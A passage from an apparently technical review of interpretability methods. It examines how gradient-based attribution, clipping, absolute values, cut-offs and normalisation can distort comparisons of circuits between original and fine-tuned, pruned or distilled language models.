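| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

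In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patches were so large that the curvature at the start did not represent the rest of the path well. The sigmoid example also overshoots at a logit of 1, where the correction moves the estimate from 0.393 to 0.575, past the true value of 0.462. Using five steps instead of one gives 0.467.

No method came close to the true effect on factual prompts. Averaging gradients along a head's own path should give the true effect if the steps are small enough, but in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. Part of the measured error therefore probably comes from something other than step size.

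Gradient estimates can mislead comparisons between models, as one head in GPT-2 Small shows. Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) detects repeated names, and its true effect on the name task is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks it 27th, while the one-step correction gives 0.404 and ranks it 12th. If fine-tuning made the model's response to this head linear without changing the head's true effect, the attribution patching estimate would more than quadruple. The reliability score does flag the head, at 1.32.

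The correction is less useful as a final score than it looks from these figures. It takes little compute because Zhang and Wang compute one product for all components together and read off each component's part, but that part includes the component's interactions with all the others as well as its own curvature. A separate product for each component would avoid this mixing, but it would take more compute than an exact patch, which needs only one forward pass. Path gradients for individual heads also take more compute than exact patching. On Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps for each of 1,024 heads take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes. The curvature is best used to decide which components to patch.

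### Correction from a few exact measurements

Patching a component exactly also gives the error in its estimate, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these errors to improve the estimates for components that were not patched. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on many components having errors of the same sign on a given prompt. It sorts the components of a layer into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and patches a small random sample from each group. It then adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate and uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

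Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP's average error on three tasks was 17 to 26 per cent lower than that of a method that used the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the name task in Gemma-2-9B.

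A component's errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so its average error on some prompts can be used to correct its average score on others. On factual prompts, this correction cut the error of average scores by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without any exact patching on the new prompts. But it raised the error by 52 per cent on the name task in Qwen2.5, probably because the measurements came mainly from prompts on which a head's estimate was large. Where the correction helps, it is projected to save more computation than it requires after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

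Both versions need care when there are two models, and each model needs its own measurements. Adding one median to every unmeasured component preserves their order but changes their sum. If the medians for the two models differ by 0.0001 through sampling error alone, 14,000 neurons will together appear to have gained or lost 1.4. A researcher who learns the recurring errors in the original model and applies them to the changed one assumes that the two models curve alike, which is in doubt.

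### What integrated gradients fixes and what it leaves

Ordinary attribution patching gives every component a score of zero when the gradient at the clean prompt is zero. This always happens when the output measure is KL divergence from the clean output, because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the clean prompt. EAP-IG solves this problem by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, where the gradient is no longer zero.

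The problem can be serious with other measures too. Hanna and colleagues found that, for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, circuits chosen using ordinary gradient scores did not reproduce the model's behaviour until they contained 1,000 connections. The scores had missed the essential connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG found.

Although EAP-IG found better circuits, it did not reliably estimate the sizes of effects more accurately. Across the six tasks, its scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching, always more strongly than ordinary gradient scores did. However, its total error was not consistently lower, and the gap between the two methods was small compared with the errors. Scores can correlate highly with exact patching and still all be too large or too small by some factor, which may differ between two models.

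Some of the error comes from the choice of points along the path. The formula of Hanna and colleagues includes the clean end of the path and leaves out the corrupted end, while that of Li and Subramani does the reverse. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint of each step, which makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps at no extra cost. For the sigmoid example, five steps give these results:

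| Method | Logit at 1 | Logit at 5 | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.462 | 0.041 | 11-fold |
| Gradient at the clean end only | 0.393 | 0.013 | 30-fold |
| Five gradients, including the clean end | 0.460 | 0.033 | 14-fold |
| Five gradients, including the corrupted end | 0.460 | 0.049 | 9-fold |
| Five gradients at midpoints | 0.463 | 0.041 | 11-fold |

The other problem is that EAP-IG moves all components together, and more steps cannot fix this. Activation patching moves one component and lets only the later ones respond. In the toy model from the first section, MLP layer M multiplies the larger of the two heads' outputs by 4. On the blended prompts, the outputs of A and B shrink in proportion, so A's stays larger and its gradient is 4 throughout. EAP-IG therefore gives A a score of 4, while its exact noising score is 1.

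When B is off and M multiplies by 5 in the changed model, A's score rises from 1 to 5 under exact patching, but only from 4 to 5 under EAP-IG. The EAP-IG comparison therefore almost completely hides the loss of B, the backup head. Ordinary attribution patching also gives 4 and 5. The reliability score doesn't reveal the problem either, because M's response to A is a straight line until A falls below B, so the curvature at the start is zero.

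Variants of EAP-IG differ in their paths. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, distinguishes a version that blends the inputs once from one that blends the activations of each layer separately. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model's gradients to avoid flat regions. That may help within one model, but in a comparison the two models' scores then come from different paths, which can itself make the scores differ.

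### Screening both models and patching the union

For heads and whole layers on short prompts, the simplest solution is to patch everything exactly in both models. Kramár and colleagues also advise ordinary patching for whole layers, where the linear estimate is least trustworthy. For neurons or connections, gradients can narrow the search:

1. Estimate the effect of every component in both models, with the same prompts, output measure, method and number of steps.
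2. In each model, flag the components with large estimates and those with a reliability score above 0.3. Flag an estimate of exactly zero if the curvature is not zero, because the score is then undefined.
3. Combine the two lists, and add a random sample of components that neither list contains.
4. Patch every component on the combined list exactly in both models, on fresh prompts, and subtract the exact effects.

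Flagging components by the size of their estimates as well as by reliability catches cases like head A, which has a large estimate but a reliability score of zero. Fresh prompts matter because some components make the list only because of chance noise in the first set.

Researchers need to patch the whole union in both models. Suppose a researcher patches L4H11 exactly in the changed model, where it was flagged, but keeps the gradient estimate for the original. Even if the two models were identical, the head's importance would appear to rise from 0.174 to 0.765. The extra computation is modest. If each model's list contains 15 per cent of the components and half of each list overlaps with the other, the union contains 22.5 per cent.

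The random sample gives an upper bound on how many components the screen may have missed. If none of 300 randomly sampled unflagged components differs between the models by more than the noise floor, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all unflagged components do. In an MLP layer with 14,336 neurons, that could still be more than 100 neurons.

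## Handling signs, clipping and cut-offs

Subtracting one model's scores from the other's gives a signed difference for each component. Researchers often simplify these differences by counting only the decreases, taking absolute values or keeping only the components above a cut-off. These steps can make noise look like a change, and some hide a real reversal.

### Losses made of noise

Clipping sets changes of one sign to zero. For example, a study of compression damage might define a component's loss as its original score minus its new score, count every gain as zero, and add up the losses.

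Suppose a component has not changed, and its measured loss *X* is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Without clipping, positive and negative errors cancel on average. Clipping keeps only the positive ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,0)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,s$$

An unchanged component therefore shows an average loss of 0.4*s*, and nothing in the total offsets it.

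Suppose a model has twelve layers, none of which has changed, and the noise is *s* = 0.1 in ten of them and *s* = 0.3 in the other two. After clipping, each of the ten quieter layers has an expected "loss" of 0.04 and each of the two noisier ones 0.12, for an expected total of 0.64. The two noisier layers account for 0.24 of this, or 37.5 per cent, although they are only a sixth of the layers. Using four times as many prompts halves all the expected losses but leaves that percentage unchanged, so more prompts won't correct the shares if the researcher later computes them from clipped losses.

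Noise also tends to be larger where scores are larger. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. False losses therefore tend to appear in the components that mattered most in the original model, where a reader would expect compression to do damage.

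This bias comes mostly from the many components that barely changed. It is much smaller for large real losses. If the true loss is *s*, the average clipped loss is 1.08*s*. If the component truly gained *s*, the average clipped loss is 0.08*s*.

### What absolute values hide

Taking absolute values doubles the bias, because pure noise has an average absolute value of 0.8*s*. It also makes a component that now works against the right answer look like one that still supports it.

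The result depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 2 on each of four prompts in the original model, so it scores 2 under every method. The table shows its score in three possible changed models.

| Effects in the changed model | Signed average | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute value before averaging |
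|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the signed average gives three different values. However, it doesn't distinguish the component in the second row from one that does nothing, so it helps to report the average absolute effect as well.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also determines whether more data helps. If a component has no true effect and its measurements have standard deviation σ across prompts, taking absolute values first gives a score of about 0.8σ however many prompts there are. Averaging over *N* prompts first gives about 0.8σ/√*N*, which is ten times smaller with 100 prompts.

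Papers differ on whether to average scores before or after taking absolute values. Wu and colleagues average the signed scores and then keep the connections with the largest absolute values. This makes sense for building a circuit, because connections that work against the right answer also shape the output. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, take the absolute value at each token before averaging, and they state that the result measures magnitude, not signed effect. Such a score can show which heads are active in a task but not whether a head's effect has reversed.

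### A circuit that changed sign

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a reversal of this kind in GPT-2. They pruned the model in twelve ways, removing either attention heads or MLP neurons, chosen by weight size or at random, at 30, 50 or 70 per cent. They did not retrain the model afterwards.

Earlier researchers had mapped the 26 heads that GPT-2 uses for the name-completion task, so Faumi and Sumanathilaka could track heads whose roles were known. Name Movers copy the right name to the output, and Backup Name Movers take over if those heads fail. Negative Name Movers make the right name less likely. S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. On 300 sentences, the original model had an average logit difference of 2.942 and chose the right name 94.8 per cent of the time.

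Removing 30 per cent of the neurons by weight size gave the worst result of the twelve. Accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two names, and the logit difference fell to −2.475. The Name Movers still copied a name, but usually the wrong one. Their direct logit attribution went from +3.576 to −1.102, or −30.8 per cent of its original value. One of them, head 6 in layer 9, gave 65 per cent of its attention to the wrong name and 5 per cent to the right one.

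All 26 heads were still present, and a check of their weights found nothing missing, because pruning neurons doesn't change the heads' weights. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was also misleading. It was 74.6 for this model and 140.1 for the model that had lost 30 per cent of its heads at random, although the second model did better on names (36.4 per cent).

The next table shows how different ways of handling signs would change the comparison. The last three columns give the Name Movers' contribution as a percentage of its original value.

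| Pruned by weight size | Accuracy (%) | Signed | Negative scores set to zero | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of neurons | 17.7 | −30.8 | 0 | 30.8 |
| 30% of heads | 51.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 50% of heads | 45.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the absolute values of the scores makes the model that most often picks the wrong name appear to have kept the most of its mechanism, while setting negative scores to zero makes that model look the same as the one that has lost all its Name Movers.

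Counting only losses would also distort the total. In the 17.7 per cent model, the contributions of the Name Movers, Backup Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads fell by a combined 5.92, while the Negative Name Movers' contribution rose by about 2.58. The net fall was 3.34, which counting only losses would overstate by 77 per cent.

Percentages of the original value are hard to read when the original is negative. The Negative Name Movers' contribution went from −2.094 to about +0.48, which favours the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report this as −23.0 per cent of the original and present it as part of the damage. A negative percentage means harm for the Name Movers but help for the Negative Name Movers.

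The patching results have a similar problem. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compare patching effects in the original and pruned models using Cohen's *d*, a standardised difference. They conclude that pruning decoupled or inverted the role of the Negative Name Movers, rather than just weakening it, because *d* is negative for these heads in all twelve pruned models. But *d* is negative (−0.345) even in the model where pruning half the heads by weight size removed these heads completely. Subtracting zero from a negative original effect gives a negative number, so the sign may show only that the effect disappeared.

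The reversal of the Name Movers is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of the original logit difference is only about 0.1. The explanation is less certain, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons but write in their methods section that they removed the smallest. They also used a single random seed, so their comparison of pruning by size with pruning at random relies on one random draw for each setting. They describe their account of failure modes as a hypothesis to test on other circuits.

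### Why components appear and disappear at a cut-off

Many studies reduce each model's scores to a list of important components and compare the lists. With a cut-off of 0.100, a component that falls from 0.101 to 0.099 counts as lost, while one that falls from 0.900 to 0.200 counts as unchanged.

If a component's true score is exactly at the cut-off in both models, and the two measurements have independent noise, it has a 50 per cent chance of appearing on one model's list but not the other's. The chance is still 27 per cent if the true score is one noise standard deviation above the cut-off in both models, and 4 per cent if it is two.

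A general change in scale also affects which components pass a fixed cut-off. If the changed model is more confident and every effect grows by half, a component that scored 0.08 now scores 0.12 and seems to be new. A list of the top *n* components avoids this problem, but its length is fixed, so every addition forces a deletion, and a component can drop off just because others rose.

The turnover can be large even when the model has not changed. Suppose the true scores of a model's components follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. Two sets of scores from the same model then have a correlation of 0.8, but their top-5-per-cent lists share only about half of their members. In a comparison of two models, the other half would count as lost or new. Real scores usually include a few very large values, which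 are more likely to stay in the list than this example suggests.

Tests on real models also show lists changing more than behaviour does. *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two sets of examples from the same pools for Gemma-2-2B. The Jaccard index between the two resulting circuits was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. Steering the model with directions made from either draw's circuits reduced each behaviour by nearly the same amount.

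Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a copying task with groups of common or rare words and extracted 75 circuits by removing connections whose effect fell below a threshold. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but connections that appeared in only one group's circuit also helped with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Moving the threshold one step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three but changed how well circuits transferred between groups by at most 5.5 percentage points.

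Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their tests could detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, the same procedure found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The study concerns different inputs to one model, but different lists of components can also describe the same computation when comparing two models.

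How scores are combined across prompts also matters. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.086 on the year task using the median of the scores, but using the sum instead raised it to 0.571. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in vision models became consistently more stable as the number of images increased.

### Choosing components by their score in one model

A researcher may avoid comparing lists by choosing the top components in the original model and measuring how their scores change. This biases the comparison towards finding a drop. Some components are chosen because noise raised their scores, and those scores will tend to be lower in the other model even if the components are just as important there.

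In the example with true scores of standard deviation 1 and noise of 0.5, the top 5 per cent of components have an average measured score of 2.31. When measured again, the same components average 1.84, a fall of 20 per cent even though the model has not changed. If the researcher instead chose the top 5 per cent by the second measurement, their average would appear to rise by 25 per cent from the first measurement to the second. Whether fine-tuning appeared to weaken or strengthen components would therefore depend on which model the researcher used to select them.

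Even without noise, the result depends on which model the top components are taken from. The changed model's top components are more likely to include those that fine-tuning strengthened and to leave out those it weakened.

Batra and colleagues studied the features of a sparse dictionary in the vision-language model PaliGemma 2. They took the ten spatial features whose removal most harmed the instruction-tuned model and removed the same features from the version before instruction tuning. Accuracy on spatial questions fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points in the tuned model and 3.2 in the earlier one. For two of the features, removal slightly improved the earlier model. Batra and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning amplified the features' causal contribution.

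Noise in the selection probably explains only part of this gap. Removing ten random features from the tuned model changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +1.0 points. If that is typical of the noise, picking the most harmful of about 1,400 candidates might add roughly three points to the largest effects, well short of nine. But the result still covers only ten features, chosen because they were strong after tuning. Testing whether tuning strengthened spatial features in general would also require choosing the ten strongest in the earlier model and measuring their effect in the tuned one.

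### Node and edge counts during fine-tuning

These problems bear on the conclusion of *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections (edges) between a model's components (nodes). Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially did badly on. At a series of checkpoints, they scored the connections with EAP-IG, took absolute values and kept the top 5 per cent as the circuit. They then counted how many components and how many connections had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint. To get a change rate for each, they averaged its counts over all pairs of consecutive checkpoints and expressed the average as a percentage of the number in the initial circuit. The rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components.

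This way of counting would make connections appear to change more than components even if fine-tuning had no preference for changing connections. For a model of this size, Bayat Makou and colleagues count 80,581 connections among about 400 heads and MLP layers, so a 5 per cent list contains about 4,000 connections, or roughly ten for each component. If a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, it can lose nine of ten and still count as unchanged. A fair test would compare two circuits found in the same checkpoint with different prompts, and check whether the ratio of changed connections to changed components is smaller than it is after fine-tuning.

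Keeping a fixed 5 per cent of connections also makes the number gained nearly equal the number lost, so these counts can't show whether the mechanism grew or shrank. Connections near the cut-off may enter and leave several times, adding to the rate each time. Because the scores are absolute values, a connection that switches from helping to hurting stays on the list.

Wang and colleagues tested their circuits for faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. The score was above 80 per cent for most tasks throughout training, and the lowest in the main set was 77.52 per cent, for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning, so the lists are far from arbitrary. But two different circuits can both be faithful, as in the copying task, so these scores don't establish that the tuned model needs its new connections. Running the tuned model with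 only the original circuit's connections would test that directly.

They also altered between 10 and 90 per cent of the problems and measured how much each circuit overlapped with the one from the unaltered data. The circuits of both the original and the tuned model were much more stable than those of a randomly initialised model. This comes close to measuring the noise floor, which many studies don't attempt. However, a random model is an easy baseline to beat. Two random lists of 5 per cent would have a Jaccard index of only about 0.026, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that an overlap of 0.53 between circuits from different random seeds was 205 times the chance level. The overlap between the original and tuned circuits should instead be compared with each circuit's overlap with itself on altered data, to see whether it is lower.

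A training experiment provides the best evidence that the counts contain real information. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, and gave larger matrices to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Average accuracy across the five tasks was 92.6 per cent, against 88.6 per cent when five random layers received the larger matrices. So the changed connections help locate layers where extra capacity is useful. Most of the changes lay in the middle layers, so a control that always gives the larger matrices to middle layers would show whether the circuits add anything to that simple rule.

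The number of changes also fell during training, which fits a circuit that is stabilising. This decline is stronger evidence that the circuits converge than that connections matter more than components.

### When a one-sided score makes sense

Counting only losses is reasonable when only a loss would affect the decision and the researcher decides this before seeing the scores. A developer who wants to know whether pruning weakened the heads behind refusals of harmful requests may not care if some of them became stronger. Counting how many neurons in a quantised model stay above the original model's cut-off is also one-sided. Some measures, such as KL divergence, are never negative. In all these cases, the researcher still needs to compare the result with what noise alone would produce.

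A researcher can estimate the clipped total expected by chance by randomly swapping the two models' scores. They flip a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the scores of all components together, then recompute the total across prompts, and repeat the whole procedure a thousand times. If the real total is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, it gives no evidence of a loss. In the twelve-layer example, the shuffled totals would average about 0.64.

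When the question is simply what changed, a two-sided comparison is better:

1. Split the prompts into two sets. On the first, choose the components that score highly in either model, by absolute value.
2. On the second set, compute the signed change for each chosen component, with an interval from resampling the prompts. Give both original scores, so that a reader can tell a weaker effect from a reversed one.
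3. Report gains, losses and the net change separately, including for components whose interval contains zero.
4. If the study needs lists, repeat the comparison at neighbouring cut-offs, and report the overlap between the two models beside the overlap between two samples from the same model.
5. Before calling a component or connection new, test whether the changed model works as well with the original model's list.

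A study can also use two cut-offs instead of one. A component then counts as lost only if it is clearly above the upper cut-off in the original model and clearly below the lower one in the changed model. Many components will fall in between, and the study should report those as undecided.

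## Dividing scores by a total

Importance scores often differ in overall size between two models, for example because one model is more confident. To put the scores on the same scale, researchers may divide each component's score by the sum of all the scores in its model, which gives the component's share of the total. The shares in each model add up to 1, so a change in one component's score also changes every other component's share.

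### One gain and three apparent losses

Suppose a model has four components with importance scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Fine-tuning raises the last score to 6 and leaves the others as they were, so the total rises from 10 to 15. A common way to express the change in a share is the symmetric relative difference, which divides the change by the sum of the two values:

$$E = \frac{p' - p}{p' + p}$$

Here $p$ is the component's share in the original model and $p'$ is its share in the changed model. For non-negative scores, $E$ lies between −1 and 1, and swapping the two models only flips its sign.

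| Component | Score | Share | Change in share | Symmetric relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 4 | 0.40 → 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| Second | 3 → 3 | 0.30 → 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.2 |
| Third | 2 → 2 | 0.20 → 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.2 |
| Fourth | 1 → 6 | 0.10 → 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.6 |

The first three components each lose a third of their share, although nothing about them changed. To see why they all get −0.2, take a component whose score is $s$ in both models, and let $T$ and $T'$ be the totals before and after fine-tuning:

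$$E = \frac{s/T' - s/T}{s/T' + s/T} = \frac{T - T'}{T + T'}$$

The score $s$ cancels, so every unchanged component gets the same value. In real data, this artifact would show up as a cluster of components around a single nonzero value.

If a component's score grows by a factor $r$ and the total grows by a factor $t$, then $E = (r - t)/(r + t)$, so a component appears to gain only if its score grows faster than the total. If fine-tuning had also raised the first score from 4 to 5, the total would be 16 and the first component's $E$ would be −0.12, even though its score grew by a quarter.

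Suppose a researcher looking for damage sets all gains to zero. The fourth component disappears from the results, leaving only losses in three components that did not change. Unlike the false losses that clipping creates from noise, these would remain even with unlimited prompts. Gains and losses in share always balance (0.30 each in the example), so the total lost share will be above zero whenever any share changes.

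### Changes that leave no trace

If fine-tuning doubles every score, to 8, 6, 4 and 2, all four shares stay the same and every component gets zero. The same happens if compression cuts every score to a tenth, even though the model may have almost lost the behaviour.

The symmetric relative difference also doesn't show how large a component's scores are. Rises from 0.001 to 0.003 and from 1 to 3 both give 0.5. On a heat map, the two would have the same colour, although the first could easily be noise. A component that rises from exactly zero to any positive score gets 1, the maximum.

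Noise can also change the shares by inflating the total. Suppose both models have 100 further components that do nothing, and the researcher takes the absolute values of the scores. If the noise in these components has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the original model, their absolute scores average 0.04 and add 4 to the total. If the noise is twice as large in the changed model, they add 8. The working components still score 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the total rises from 14 to 18, so each of them gets −0.125. Signed scores avoid this bias, but their total can be negative or close to zero, which makes the shares meaningless.

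A reader who knows the two totals can undo the division. Let $R = (T' - T)/(T' + T)$. The symmetric relative difference of the raw scores is then

$$E_{\text{raw}} = \frac{E + R}{1 + ER}$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.2. The three unchanged components return to zero, and the fourth goes from 0.6 to 0.71, the value for a rise from 1 to 6.

### Emergent heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) used this measure to study how training for reasoning changes a model's attention heads. It compared Qwen2.5-Math models with versions trained further in three ways. Distillation trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on worked solutions. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

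They scored connections with EAP-IG, kept the top 5,000 and then applied a cut-off of 0.1. To get the importance $S$ of a head $h$, they added up the absolute scores of its outgoing connections over all problems $x$. They then divided by the total for all heads $k$ in the same model to get the head's share $p$:

$$S(h) = \sum_x \sum_v |s_x(h \to v)|, \qquad p(h) = \frac{S(h)}{\sum_k S(k)}$$

The inner sum covers only the connections that remain in the circuit for problem $x$. The change in a head is $E$, the symmetric relative difference between its shares in the two models. The denominator of $E$ includes an added $10^{-6}$ to prevent division by zero. The SFT and GRPO values are averages of $E$ over several checkpoints.

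Park and colleagues say they normalise scores to compare models. They also acknowledge that, because the circuits depend on a fixed threshold, the measure captures only how importance moves within the top-scoring circuits.

Normalising makes sense in this study because the two models had opposite prompts. Each model's clean text was an answer in its own style, such as "To determine the molecular ..." for the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem ..." for the reasoning model. Its corrupted text was an answer from the other model.

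This swap would change the scores even if the two models had identical weights. The output measure was typically KL divergence, which depends on which of the two outputs is the reference. If a model gives two tokens equal probability after one text and a 90–10 split after the other, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. Dividing by the total removes a difference that scales all heads' scores equally. But the swap also changes the gradients by different amounts for different heads, which division can't correct. A simple control would be to score the original model with both arrangements and measure $E$ without any training.

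The cut-off can also make a uniform increase in scores look like the emergence of a new head. Suppose head P has one connection that scores 0.3, and head Q has three that score 0.06 each. With a cut-off of 0.1, Q's connections are excluded, so P scores 0.3 and Q scores zero. If every connection's score doubles, Q's connections pass the cut-off, and P scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.36. Their shares go from 1 and 0 to 0.625 and 0.375, so P gets −0.23 and Q gets 1. Without the cut-off, their shares would not change and both would get zero.

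Park and colleagues' main finding concerns "emergent" heads, which appear in the changed model's circuit but not in the original's. For AIME'24, a set of mathematics competition problems, they list 56 heads for the original 1.5B model. They list 32 emergent heads after distillation, 34 after SFT, and 19 or 20 after GRPO, depending on the training data. Most of the SFT heads stayed in the circuit for the rest of training. The GRPO heads entered and left the circuit during training, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

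These lists depend on which connections stay in the circuit, so the change in the total doesn't affect them, but the cut-off and the swapped prompts do. The heads with large values of $E$ broadly match those that often appear in the circuits, but this is weak support because both results come from the same EAP-IG scores. The contrast between SFT and GRPO may also partly reflect the strength of training, since SFT's learning rate was 40 times that of the main GRPO run.

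Park and colleagues also applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, comparing whole attention blocks, MLP blocks and the residual stream. They used a sparse dictionary to divide the residual stream into features, but kept the blocks whole. Because they added absolute scores, dividing a component into features can increase its total. For example, if a dictionary splits an effect of 1 into features that score +2 and −1, the absolute total is 3. Each model had its own dictionary, so a difference in how the dictionaries split effects could raise the residual stream's share and lower the blocks' shares.

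### Removing the emergent heads

Park and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by setting the outputs of about five to ten heads to zero and measuring the model's accuracy. The next table gives the results for the two distilled models. AMC is another mathematics competition, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the trivia heads come from circuits for general-knowledge questions.

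| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | only in original's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | trivia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | reasoning | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | only in original's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
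| 7B | trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5B model, removing the reasoning heads lowered every score. But removing heads from the original model's circuit did more damage on GPQA and AMC, and removing trivia heads destroyed the model's performance. In the 7B model, removing the reasoning heads raised three of the four scores, including a rise from 40.0 to 53.3 on AIME'24. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so that rise is about four problems, and the 1.5B model's fall on AIME'24 is one problem.

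Another test casts doubt on whether these heads are new. When Park and colleagues removed a handful of SFT heads from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its score fell from 13.3 to 0 on AIME'24, from 38.5 to 0.05 on AMC and from 56.0 to 0.10 on MATH, a broader set of mathematics problems. The starting scores are those of the original model, so it seems that the original already depended on heads that SFT supposedly added.

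Setting a head to zero is a severe test because it removes the head's constant output, which later components may rely on, as well as the part that varies with the prompt. In a pilot on the distilled 1.5B model, Park and colleagues tried a milder version that replaced each head's output with its average. Replacing five reasoning heads this way lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did replacing five heads from the original model's circuit. They concluded that this version did not separate the groups well and used zeros instead, but the same result would also be expected if the two groups mattered equally. They interpret a large drop from zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

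The results still support the conclusion that further training changes which connections score highest, subject to the control for swapped prompts. The small distilled model also appears to need some of the heads on the list. The results don't establish the stronger conclusion that training creates specialised reasoning heads. On the heat maps, the order of the heads is more informative than the sign of $E$. Each model's head scores are all divided by the same total, so a head with a higher $E$ grew by a larger factor than one with a lower $E$, apart from the effects of the cut-off and the prompts. A negative $E$ doesn't show that a head became weaker unless the total stayed the same or fell.

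### Dividing by the clean–corrupted gap

Dividing by a model's own clean–corrupted gap can create the same artifact as dividing by its total. Suppose each of the four scores is the amount by which noising that component lowers the logit difference, the effects are additive, and the logit difference on the corrupted prompt is zero. The gap is then 10 in the original model and 15 in the changed one, so dividing by the gap gives the shares in the first table.

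In real networks, the effects may not add up to the gap. Backup heads hide some effects, and two components in a chain can both get credit for the same effect. An unchanged effect still gets a score of $(G - G')/(G + G')$, where $G$ and $G'$ are the two gaps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses a related measure, the fractional decrease in logit difference. With this measure, the first component's effect would fall from 40 to 27 per cent.

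One reason to prefer the undivided effect, given by Heimersheim and Nanda, is that a component adds its output to the residual stream, so it can easily raise the logit difference by 1 but can't easily multiply it by 1.5. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 contributes 1 to the logit difference regardless of the other components, but dividing by the gap makes the head's score depend on them. The argument is weaker for a component whose output depends on how large the logit difference already is.

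The details of the formula can matter too. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that is not a transformer, uses

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{\left|D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}\right|}$$

The absolute value is the paper's own addition. Without it, a patch could score well by making the model even more wrong on a prompt it already gets wrong. But the absolute value makes it harder to compare two models. A patch that fully restores the clean behaviour scores 1 if the logit difference is higher on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, and −1 if it is lower. If fine-tuning changes which of the two prompts has the higher logit difference, a component's score can change sign even if patching it fully restores the clean behaviour in both models.

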